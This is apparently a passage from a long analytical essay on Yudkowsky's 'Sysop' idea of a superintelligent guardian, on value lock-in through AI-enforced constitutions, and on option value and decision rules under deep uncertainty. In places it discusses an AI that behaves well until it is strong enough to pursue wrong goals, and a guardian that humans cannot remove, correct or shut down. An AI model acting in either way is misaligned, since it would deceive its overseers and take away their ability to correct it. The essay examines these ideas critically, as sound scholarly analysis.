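Yudkowsky also has to show that independent powers couldn't prevent these disasters by agreement. In the March 2000 exchange, another list member suggested fleeing to Alpha Centauri or relying on mutually assured destruction. Yudkowsky thought that even Andromeda would be too close to a hostile superintelligence, and said that mutually assured destruction wouldn't work for nanotechnology or for superhuman minds. He gave no reason there, but one might be that deterrence requires the victim to survive long enough to strike back and to know who attacked, and a superintelligent attacker could perhaps prevent both.

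The other man also asked about being the "Pact" himself, apparently meaning that he would keep the peace in place of a Sysop. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't trust the man, couldn't see his source code, and almost certainly wouldn't trust it if he could. That is a good reason not to rely on a human who is about to become superintelligent, but a weaker reason for AIs to refuse an agreement with one another. AIs might be able to inspect each other's goals, though each would need some way to prove that it was running the code it showed.

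An agreement strong enough to police every polis would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. So the dilemma is at best an argument for some supreme authority, which needn't be an AI. Some people on the Extropians list favoured Earthweb, a scheme for making decisions through markets and reputations. One of them argued that whatever system controlled matter at the lowest level could enforce a human consensus as firmly as it could enforce an AI's will. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would have to be superintelligent itself, and that no human or group should have that much power. But this is a reason to prefer a Sysop only if we can trust it more than people.

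He was equally sceptical about rules for the people who build AI. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Bill Hibbard, who supported government regulation, to name one specific rule that would improve the odds of a safe singularity if governments tried to enforce it. He said nobody had ever met this challenge. Hibbard answered that he wanted regulation because AI was very likely to be unsafe without it, which doesn't show that regulation would work. Superintelligences might still be able to devise a good rule for themselves, even though people had none in 2003.

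The fullest debate about alternatives came in August 2001. Brian Atkins, of the Singularity Institute (as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called), asked what stable outcome was possible besides a Sysop or total death. Sandberg replied that stable states are dead states. He preferred what physicists call a self-organised critical state, like that of a sandpile that keeps growing despite slides of every size. Disasters would happen, but people would keep inventing countermeasures.

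Sandberg admitted that his alternative was messy and hard to analyse, which he thought put it at an unfair disadvantage against ideas that are easy to state. Atkins called the alternative gambling. He wouldn't accept even a disaster that killed 100,000 people, and he saw no reason to expect humanity to survive once six billion individuals had far greater powers. The sandpile has a serious weakness. A pile recovers from a slide because part of it remains, whereas Yudkowsky's aggressor would leave nobody to invent a countermeasure. But we can't infer how likely such an aggressor is from the mere possibility of one.

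### Whether a guardian could keep watch

Sandberg's own objection was that a Sysop could never recognise every danger. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Sandberg thought there would likewise be threats that no finite amount of computing could identify. A Sysop would have to either let them through or confine people to a small range of things it knew to be safe. If it met a threat it couldn't handle, everyone might die because it had kept them from dispersing. A contributor to *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* similarly asked how many hours or years ahead a Sysop would try to predict, given how quickly small errors grow in such forecasts.

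Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything it came across to see what it did, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. This doesn't fully answer Sandberg, since a program that behaves well for a simulated year may do something else the day after. But the Sysop wouldn't always need to predict what a program will do, just as an operating system can block a program from erasing somebody else's files without having predicted the attempt. Sandberg's objection applies best to harm that nobody can stop once it begins. In December 2001 Jeff Bone, another critic, gave the example of a particle accelerator that accidentally destroys the vacuum of space.

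Sandberg also compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who governs badly because no ruler can know what everyone wants. An AI might do better, but it would have to process about as much information as the whole of society, and grow whenever society grew. Civilisation might eventually use most of its resources to watch itself. Atkins replied that the Sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being under it. After examining a new device, it could store the result and send it to all its copies.

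Much depends on whether checking an action takes less computing than performing it. If a check takes 1 per cent as much, the Sysop can grow along with society and still use only a small share of all computing. If it has to simulate each action completely, it needs as much computing as everyone else combined. Stored results would help less than Atkins suggested, because things that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A thousand safe devices form 499,500 pairs, in addition to all the combinations of three or more.

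### Getting far enough ahead

A Sysop would also have to gain control. In 1998 Sandberg listed the conditions under which a technology would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. No other technology can be able to stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner must be able to detect attempts to develop a rival, be far enough ahead to prevent them, and be willing to use the technology even if desperate groups strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States had them first and still couldn't control their development elsewhere. Sandberg thought superintelligence probably wouldn't meet them either, because competing groups and early prototypes would already exist.

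His conditions make a lone conqueror less likely, as well as a Sysop. If no AI can get far enough ahead to dominate the others, then no aggressor can defeat them one after another, which weakens the case for a guardian in a world where attack beats defense. But destroying everyone is easier than ruling them, because an AI that only wanted destruction wouldn't need to find every hidden laboratory or even survive the war. The expectation that desperate people would respond by starting a war might also deter a benevolent AI from taking control, but not a malevolent one.

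Sandberg's point about rival groups depends on how quickly a lead grows and how quickly discoveries spread. A Sysop is feasible if a lead of a few months grows into a huge advantage, but if such a lead hardly matters, a Sysop probably needs the agreement of the leader's rivals.

### Power without corruption

People who object to a Sysop usually object to its power. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) summarizes one listener's memories of a talk that Yudkowsky gave to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. In that account, the audience was amused but objected strongly that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Samantha Atkins, writing on the Extropians list in May 2001, called the Sysop too pat and full of danger.

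Yudkowsky answered her by separating absolute physical power from absolute social power. He said the first superhuman AI to improve itself would have nearly unlimited physical power within reach, whether anyone liked it or not. It could choose not to use that power, and if it never used it, the AI might as well not exist for us. He still held that humans abuse power because of how they evolved, and that an AI needn't share that weakness. He admitted that his case for letting the Transition Guide become as powerful as possible depended entirely on this claim that only humans are corruptible.

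A guardian could turn out badly even if he is right that power wouldn't change an AI's character as it changes some people's. An AI whose goals were wrong from the start could behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them. According to the arguments about convergent goals, it would have a reason to do so even if evolution hadn't shaped it. The programmers may also misjudge their own work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, and the title suggests he thought they were foolish.

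In December 2001 Yudkowsky compared a Sysop to the laws of physics. He argued that people feel safe when a mindless law makes it impossible to hurt them, but expect a mind that protects them to boss them around. Gordon Worley had suggested a version called the Unix Scenario, in which the underlying system isn't conscious. Yudkowsky thought this less plausible but easier for people to accept. In his view, a superintelligence that doesn't want to interfere with you is as good a safeguard as a physical barrier.

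Trusting a Sysop as we trust physical law is reasonable if we know what the superintelligence wants. We trust the law of gravity because people have tested it countless times, and nobody had to write it. A Sysop's motives could be as firm as physical law and still be wrong, and their firmness would then make them hard to correct.

Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the rule and whoever enforced it. In June 2002, Yudkowsky asked him whether the laws of physics were evil too. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between preventing a gun from firing and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the threat causes more fear and works less well. But he called a guardian that removed bad intentions from people's minds "entirely evil". His example of harmless enforcement was a ban on slavery, which modern societies enforce imperfectly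 and a Sysop could enforce completely.

The example works because the law in it is just. In the United States before the Civil War, the law required people to return escaped slaves to their owners, and many people hid them instead. If something like a Sysop had enforced the property law of 1850, nobody could have disobeyed it. When a law is enforced by the threat of punishment, people can still break it and accept the consequences, and their disobedience has been one of the ways societies discovered that a law was bad. Absolute enforcement therefore requires much more confidence in the rule, though Leitl was wrong to claim that it is always evil.

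Bone, writing on SL4 in December 2001, doubted that anyone could have such confidence. He argued that the worries a benevolent Sysop would have are based on the values of people living before the singularity, and that posthumans might find those worries quaint. Death, for example, may matter much less to someone with a backup copy. He thought the idea of creating the best possible universe was too vague for everyone to agree on. He also feared that people would give up liberty for safety, as they had begun to do after the September 11 attacks. Even so, he called the Singularity Institute's plan the best available.

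His objection is stronger against some rules than others. Suppose people with backups invent a sport in which they kill each other. A Sysop with a fixed rule against killing would ban the sport, while one that blocked only what the victims hadn't consented to would allow it. Yudkowsky's version is closer to the second, so it could still work after large changes in what people value. It would work less well if people themselves changed so much that it was unclear who had consented, as might happen when minds merge.

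### A guardian with limits

People might accept a less powerful guardian. Rost (2026) examines one such design, "bounded superintelligent authority", in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A superintelligence governs one area, such as checking that states obey treaties, and existing governments keep everything else. A constitution lets humans suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Yudkowsky's Sysop has a fairly narrow task, but humans can't remove it and its mandate doesn't expire. Atkins said that the Sysop could change its mind if the arrangement failed, but that leaves the decision to the Sysop.

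Rost tests the arrangement against six standards for human institutions: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct or shut down the authority, freedom from domination, keeping decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, and resilience when something breaks. He finds that its structure makes it fail four of them. Better design might help keep it within its task and make it more resilient, but he thinks legitimacy and domination call for new political theory. He assumes the AI is trying to do its job, so his objections apply even if Yudkowsky was right about corruption.

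Legitimacy is a problem because, on one influential view, governments owe citizens reasons they can understand. In 2016 a Wisconsin court ruled that judges could use a secret algorithm to assess offenders' risk of reoffending, provided the judges received warnings about it. That algorithm was secret only because its maker refused to disclose it, whereas a superintelligence might disclose everything and still reason in ways nobody could follow.

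Rost and Yudkowsky disagree more directly about domination. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, by which you are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. By this definition, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree. Yudkowsky held that a power nobody uses might as well not exist. Evidence about how a Sysop would behave could not settle this, because they disagree about whether even a perfectly behaved Sysop would wrong anyone.

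Rost also argues that checks that now work independently would fail together. A central bank publishes its reasoning and answers to legislators, and its leaders can be replaced when their terms end. If it explains itself badly, legislators can still see whether inflation has risen. With a superintelligence, all these checks would depend on whether people could judge its work. Three independent checks that each miss a serious failure 20 per cent of the time would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but if they depend on the same judgment, they could all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

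The limits on its task might not last either, and each step in expanding them could be sensible and popular. Legislatures might hand over more areas because the AI did well in the first, let it exceed its mandate in a crisis, or find that the boundaries were never clear. After a pandemic, a Sysop that stopped assaults might also begin to prevent people from spreading infections, and then somebody would point out that pollution, too, harms people without their consent.

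Rost acknowledges the obvious objection that standards taken from democratic theory are bound to condemn a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that his framework gives varied results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet its standard for accountability. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but those all involve roughly equal minds, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever pass. He is more convincing when he says that the failures reveal an assumption political theorists never had to state.

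He suggests that a workable arrangement would need several AIs checking one another and should cover only areas where people can judge the results. Using several AIs revives Yudkowsky's worry about the ace of spades. Preventing coercion is an area where people can partly judge the results, because most people know when someone has attacked them, but victims in a closed simulation couldn't tell anybody.

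### A prediction that commits nobody

Yudkowsky never claimed that he or other programmers should decide whether to create a Sysop. He wrote in 2001 that the scenario was desirable only if it had good consequences, and that he would drop it if someone showed that neither of his disasters would happen or that a Sysop wouldn't prevent them. He answered most objections by arguing that a benevolent AI would discover whether they were right. If it is unsafe to put everyone under one Sysop, or if the unhappiness of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the suffering in the torturers' polises, the AI would leave many independent civilisations in place.

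According to Atkins, by August 2001 the Singularity Institute was talking about a Transition Guide instead of a Sysop, and had removed almost all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier. That December, Yudkowsky called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*" and said that discussing it was useful only to show that war between superhuman minds had at least one conceivable solution. In another message the same day, he told readers to consider the scenario "junked". He gave it up, without having found a mistake in it, because a substantial minority of people, including some leading Extropians, kept picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favours, and he was tired of fighting what he took to be an instinct.

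By June 2002 Yudkowsky wished he had never raised the subject. He told Leitl that the scenario assumes gaining control of matter at the lowest level is both possible and moral, and that someone could reject both assumptions and still want a benevolent AI. Instead of any particular arrangement, he later proposed a procedure for working out what humanity would want. His views on superintelligence have since changed much further. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on a recent debate between him, Sandberg and two other veterans of the Extropians list, describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who changed his mind radically.

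Bone thought the disclaimer was close to a tautology. Atkins had assured him that a benevolent AI wouldn't turn itself into anything that wasn't worth the risk. That is true of any AI that is both benevolent and wise enough to judge the risk, but we can't infer from it whether a particular project will produce such an AI.

Leitl objected, more practically, that whoever builds an AI to make this decision has already made one. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers must build an AI that could serve as a singleton if necessary, but denied that this gave them undue influence over the result. He may be right about that, but building such an AI is still a commitment, as Leitl argued. The programmers haven't decided that there will be a Sysop, but they have decided who will choose, and once the AI is strong enough nobody can reverse that decision. They can leave the AI to find out whether attack beats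 defence, but they need to know that it will do what they would have wanted once it has the answer.

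## What makes a commitment firm, and when waiting is worth more

Programmers who build an AI to decide about a Sysop commit everybody to much less than programmers who write the Sysop's laws themselves. We can compare such commitments by how specific they are, how hard they would be to reverse, how long they will last and how much they cover.

A commitment can be firm in one of these ways and loose in the others. A treaty that lets each country launch exactly forty rockets next year is specific, but it covers little and soon ends. A permanent ban on cruelty to conscious beings covers a lot, but people could argue for centuries about what counts as cruelty. The table compares three ways of protecting people from coercion.

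| | Non-binding principle | World constitution | Sysop |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific | Vague, since each company or government reads it in its own way | Fairly exact about offices and procedures, vaguer about rights | Exact in practice, since one AI's reading settles every case |
| How hard to reverse | A company can drop it next year | People can amend it, withdraw or revolt, all at some cost | Perhaps impossible, unless the Sysop agrees |
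| How long it lasts | As long as its supporters find it useful | Decades or centuries, if national constitutions are a guide | As long as the Sysop keeps its goals |
| How much it covers | Whoever signs up | Relations between states, and whatever else they hand over | Every use of matter within reach, though it forbids very few |

Reversibility is the hardest of these to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a decision's effects would fade if people stopped maintaining them and how far people could undo them by trying. A non-binding principle fades when people lose interest in it, but a Sysop would maintain itself. People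 would have to undo it deliberately, and it might be able to stop them.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse limits how long an arrangement is likely to last. A constitution with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the constitution will almost certainly last a thousand years and has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million. So an AI could make a rule extremely durable without eliminating the risk that it will eventually fail.

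Vague wording can make a long-lasting rule easier to live with. The American Bill of Rights has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. Few people then thought this ruled out flogging, but judges later decided it did. The rule's meaning changed without any change to its wording because new people kept interpreting it.

### Why AI could make rules last longer

Constitutions have usually failed because their founders died, later generations wanted other things, officials ignored inconvenient clauses, or a foreign army invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that a constitution could survive these threats with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. William MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

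Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then puts the AGI in charge, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. The robots also watch for anyone building robots with other loyalties. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places. Because the AIs that do the daily work will change as they learn, the government sometimes starts up a copy of the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

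The stored copies would be very hard to lose. If ten sites each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wiped out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. The surviving sites could also replace any lost copies.

Enforcement like this would help good clauses as much as bad ones. In 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment barred American states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but Southern states evaded it for most of the next century. An AI enforcer could have made it effective from the start. But it would also have prevented the ban on cruel punishments from improving through reinterpretation, since a reloaded copy of the original AI would interpret the words just as it did on the first day.

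According to MacAskill, none of this requires a single ruler of the world. One country could do it within its own borders. Two countries could put AIs in charge of a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's AIs well enough to confirm their loyalty to the treaty. Both might want this, because it would spare them the losses of a conflict.

Other technologies would remove other causes of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design the next generation to share their values. A dictatorship like that might not need to spy on anyone, because its citizens would sincerely support it. If people could edit their own minds, a zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion. Surprises would also become rarer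 as AI got better at prediction and fewer inventions were left to make.

Stalin's copies could liberalise the country whenever they liked, so in one sense the system can still change, but they never will. MacAskill therefore prefers Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in, by which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. *What is lock-in* quotes a narrower definition that Riedel has also used, by which values are locked in when an AGI singleton holds them and its values don't change. A Sysop whose goals stayed the same would meet both definitions.

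### Doubts about lock-in

Hanson (2022) rejected much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality does not keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly, and software "rots" even though it doesn't age.

Reloading the original AGI is a partial answer, since it can be copied perfectly and a company's founders can't. But software rots largely because everything around it changes. A flawless copy of a 1985 word processor is no use on a modern phone. A stored AGI would still try to enforce its constitution, but it would have to apply the text to things that nobody had heard of when it was trained. If minds regularly merged, for example, it would have to decide who could vote. It might decide the same way every time, so this kind of rot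 might leave people stuck with a rule that no longer made much sense, rather than free them from the constitution.

Hanson also objected that immortal beings can still compete. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. He argued that lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over, and the only route to this he could find in the book was Bostrom's scenario of a sudden intelligence explosion, which he doubts. MacAskill's later essay partly answers this objection by describing national constitutions, treaties, and a world where defence is so much easier than attack that no country can ever conquer another. But each of these still requires somebody to work out how to give an AI stable goals, and Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that anyone will.

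He also pointed out that whoever ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. This is fair, but a designer should worry almost as much about a mistake that lasts a billion years.

MacAskill thinks people may need to lock in a few institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. For example, international law might stop any one country from growing large enough to dominate the rest. Hanson's most important objection is that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations is itself one of the most likely causes of lock-in. That seems right, and it applies to any design that protects the future by giving someone the means to control it.

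Even people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his main discussion of it hand-wavy and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning that a good part of how well things go in the very long run would be settled by 2100. He is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

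### How ten years could become for ever

A government can become permanent without planning to. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves safe for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. If the periods keep doubling, the first ten add up to 10,230 years of rule. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

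The leaders reach escape velocity only if their risk of losing power in each period shrinks quickly, even though each period is twice as long as the last. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and would be certain to fall eventually. If it started at 10 per cent and halved every period, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

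MacAskill gives several reasons why it might. During an intelligence explosion, leaders would have good reasons to build surveillance systems, for example to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and the same systems would reveal plots against the leaders. Longer lifespans would give them more to gain from staying in power, and their AI advisers could tell them how. Almost any ruler, good or bad, can also argue that stepping down would let someone worse take over. Rulers have often tried to entrench their values with much weaker tools. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

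A government can also extend its control over time. A group might at first only keep itself in office, and later lock in particular laws. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make an arrangement permanent, and he thinks it possible that it has already passed. If the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the founders who wrote the Constitution in 1787 will have shaped the far future, even though they expected people to enforce it.

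A designer should therefore be wary of relying on the stated length of a commitment. A ten-year mandate is short if someone else decides whether to renew it, but it may last much longer if its holder can influence that decision.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that good arrangements could grow in the same way. A country that pauses AI development for a month might learn during that month that it needs three more. A commenter objected that if a constitutional convention keeps adopting rules for longer and longer periods, the world may just be sliding into lock-in. MacAskill's process is meant to differ from lock-in because people would spend the time thinking and could change their minds. But outsiders might find it hard to tell a government that needs more time to think from one making excuses to stay in power.

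### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists studying the loss of wild places partly answered the question of whether to wait for more information before making a commitment that may last forever. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when its future value is unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't mind taking risks.

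An example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, shows why. A government can keep a forest or clear it for farming. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something very valuable, such as useful genes, and 60 if not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, deciding today to keep the forest permanently is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because the government can then keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. If clearing it immediately were worth 200, an analyst who compared only the two permanent choices would wrongly choose to clear it.

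Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let P be what keeping the forest turns out to be worth and D what clearing it later turns out to be worth. The value of being able to learn before choosing is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the average over all the possibilities. The first term is what you expect if you choose after finding out, and the second is what you expect if you choose now. In the example, this comes to 230 minus 190, or 40. It can never be negative, because someone who learns something useless can ignore it. It doesn't depend on disliking risk either. But it is zero if nothing that people might learn would change their choice. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had simply used the averages.

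Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices open while people learn more. Its importance varies widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year of further learning was over 75 per cent of what people would pay on average for the improvement.

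The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to develop, they may do best to develop more even though they expect to learn something later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Creating a Sysop looks much more like an all-or-nothing choice than a choice of how much to develop.

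### Two designs and two worlds

The same reasoning applies to choosing a government for after a singularity. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and we have one design suited to each, worth 100 in that world and nothing in the other. Committing permanently to either design today is worth 50 on average, because there is an even chance of choosing the wrong one.

This example assumes that a correct choice is worth 100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a guess made today has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Waiting succeeds only if the choice is still open later and people then choose correctly, so its value is 100 times the product of those two chances. If people learn enough to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, waiting is better as long as the choice has more than a 56 per cent chance of staying open. If they will choose correctly only 60 per cent of the time, that chance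 must be above 83 per cent. If they learn nothing, waiting can at best equal a guess made today.

This assumes that people get nothing if the choice closes, but somebody else might choose for them, and not necessarily badly. If another country would pick one of the two designs at random, people who waited too long would still get 50 on average, so waiting would be at least as good as committing today unless they became worse than chance at choosing. If the other country's choice would be worth 20 on average, waiting would be at least as good as committing today if the choice had at least a 43 per cent chance of staying open with good learning, or 75 per cent with poor learning.

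The value of waiting also depends on how sure people are to begin with. If one world is 80 per cent likely, committing now to the design that suits it is worth 80. New evidence that points to the right world only 60 per cent of the time would be useless. Even if it pointed to the less likely world, the likelier one would still have a 73 per cent chance of being real, so the best choice of design would stay the same. Someone who is fairly confident can gain from waiting only if they expect evidence strong enough to change their mind.

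Waiting also looks less attractive when the commitment is less firm. Suppose people choose a design today, and there is an even chance that they will be able to replace it later, when they can choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. If nothing is lost in the meantime, today's choice is now worth 70 instead of 50. Waiting without any design would match that only if there were a 78 per cent chance that the choice would stay open. Most of the case for waiting is therefore an objection to permanent commitments, and it applies much less to a rule that people can remove.

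### When waiting doesn't help

It is easy to overestimate the chance of choosing correctly later. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Delay also gains nothing from information that arrives after the choice has closed. Some of what a designer wants to know will become clearer before an intelligence explosion, such as how quickly AI software is improving. But people may not find out whether attack beats defence until somebody has built the weapons, and they may not find out whether an AI keeps its goals for a thousand years until a thousand years have passed.

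People might even become worse at choosing. If AI systems are very persuasive and their owners have a stake in the result, a convention held during an intelligence explosion might choose correctly less than half the time. Waiting would then be worse than deciding by coin toss today, even if the choice were sure to stay open.

The chance that the choice stays open is just as uncertain, and the people who want to wait don't fully control it. A cautious government can decide not to create a Sysop, but it can't make that decision for a rival. The world government in MacAskill's example could close off the choice within ten years without announcing anything permanent. *Adding important nuances* also warns that delay sometimes means missing an important opportunity altogether, and waiting also means going without the benefits in the meantime.

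Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that waits for better science before cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't get back. But the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. An analyst who treats only the spending as irreversible will recommend too much delay.

Space may offer a similar case. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to all the galaxies within reach. They could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If a settled star system is easy to defend, whoever gets there first could keep it indefinitely. Putting off a decision about how to divide up space would then, in practice, mean first come, first served, and that outcome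 could be as permanent as anything in a constitution.

None of this shows that people should commit now. If they know too little to choose a good rule for dividing up the galaxy, they may also know too little to improve on first come, first served. Judging whether a rule would be better requires comparing it with what would happen without one, which depends on who is likely to launch the first spacecraft and what they want.

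### Choosing without probabilities

All of these calculations start from assumed probabilities. Often people can't agree on them, and sometimes nobody can even list all the possible outcomes. Researchers call this *deep uncertainty* and have proposed several rules for making decisions under it.

The following invented figures show what three arrangements would be worth, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage. An arrangement's *regret* is how much less it is worth than the best one available in the same world.

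| Arrangement | If attack wins | If defence wins | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | 70 | 25 | 47.5 | 75 |
| Treaty between powers | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Independent polises | 0 | 100 | 50 | 70 |

One approach is to give each possibility equal probability and pick the design with the highest average, which here is the polises. But the answer depends on small differences in numbers that nobody really knows. If the chance that attack wins is 52 per cent instead of 50, the Sysop has the highest average. The answer also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they count "attack wins" as two possibilities, such as viruses and lasers, its probability rises from half to two thirds.

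Another rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the treaty. This rule needs no probabilities, but its choice between two options can, oddly, depend on whether a third option that it rejects is possible. If the polises were impossible, the largest regret would be 20 for the Sysop and 25 for the treaty, so the rule would pick the Sysop. Someone who follows it might therefore choose the Sysop, then switch to the treaty on learning that the polises were possible.

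A designer could instead look for *robustness*, choosing the arrangement that does acceptably well in the most cases. If 40 is acceptable, only the treaty passes in both worlds. If the standard is 50, the treaty fails in both, while the others each pass in one. The rule is sensible, but somebody has to set the standard, and that choice may matter more than anything else.

Whatever the probability that attack wins, the treaty doesn't have the highest average, so a supporter of averages would always call choosing it a mistake. A supporter of the cautious rules would answer that they have no definite belief about that probability, and that they would rather be sure of 45 than risk ending up with nothing. That answer is quite reasonable when nobody can revise the commitment.

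Cautious decision rules don't necessarily favour waiting. Suppose people can wait until they know who has the advantage and then choose the best arrangement. The choice has a 90 per cent chance of staying open, and they get nothing if it closes. If each side is equally likely to have the advantage, waiting is worth 76.5 on average, far more than any commitment in the table. But its largest regret is 100, when defence wins and the choice has closed, so the treaty is still the best option under minimax regret. That would be true even if the chance of closing were one in a million, because minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely each case is. People with at least a rough idea of the odds therefore have good reason not to rely on it alone.

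### Whether anyone can weigh the long run

Some philosophers doubt that people can make even rough estimates of this kind, because every action has effects that nobody can trace. If a driver stops to let someone cross the road, the cars behind are delayed, some couples conceive at a different moment, and one of their children may become a tyrant. This hardly matters to the driver, because driving on might just as easily have produced a tyrant. A world constitution is a harder case, because there are serious reasons on both sides. It might prevent a thousand years of war, but it might also preserve its drafters' moral mistakes for a million years. These possibilities don't cancel out, and nobody knows how to compare them, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. If the problem is as serious as it sounds, nobody could say whether a design was worth 100 or less than nothing.

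MacAskill's essay answers a related objection, that the effects of what we do now will fade over time. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. Constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue once rulers can live for ever and copy their values exactly. This is a good reply to people who think that nothing lasts, but it makes cluelessness more worrying, because if effects faded, it wouldn't matter much that we couldn't tell the good ones from the bad ones.

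MacAskill also argues that people who think they can judge the long run in one case shouldn't refuse to do so in others. Many people who worry about the far future focus on preventing human extinction, because they think only extinction has predictable effects lasting that long. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If all life on Earth ended, he thinks there would still be a roughly even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. So preventing extinction would mainly affect who lives here, and to call that an improvement we have to think that whoever replaced us wouldn't be much better. Similarly, an AI that overthrew humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is comparing two civilisations. MacAskill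 sees no strong reason why people could make that comparison but not compare a future led by America with one led by China.

This argument works against anyone who already has views about extinction or AI takeover, which includes nearly everyone in this debate. Someone could avoid it by giving up those views, but they would then have no long-run reason to prefer waiting either.

Some commitments can also be justified without weighing the far future. A treaty that prevents a war next year saves people who would have died in it, and we can see that this is good without having an opinion about the year 10,000. If later generations can drop the treaty, most of what happens in 10,000 will depend on their decisions. A permanent rule can't be justified this way, because nearly all of the time it governs lies in the far future. Cluelessness is therefore a stronger objection to a Sysop than to a treaty,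 but only if the treaty stays temporary. If its inspectors could keep extending their ten-year terms, the people who signed it to prevent one war would have decided a great deal about the year 10,000 without meaning to.

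## Committing to a procedure and leaving the design open

People who can't agree on whether a Sysop would be better than a treaty might still agree on how to find out. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI to start from the other's estimate or from one in between. But they could agree on an AI that weighs evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, since each expects it to prove him right.

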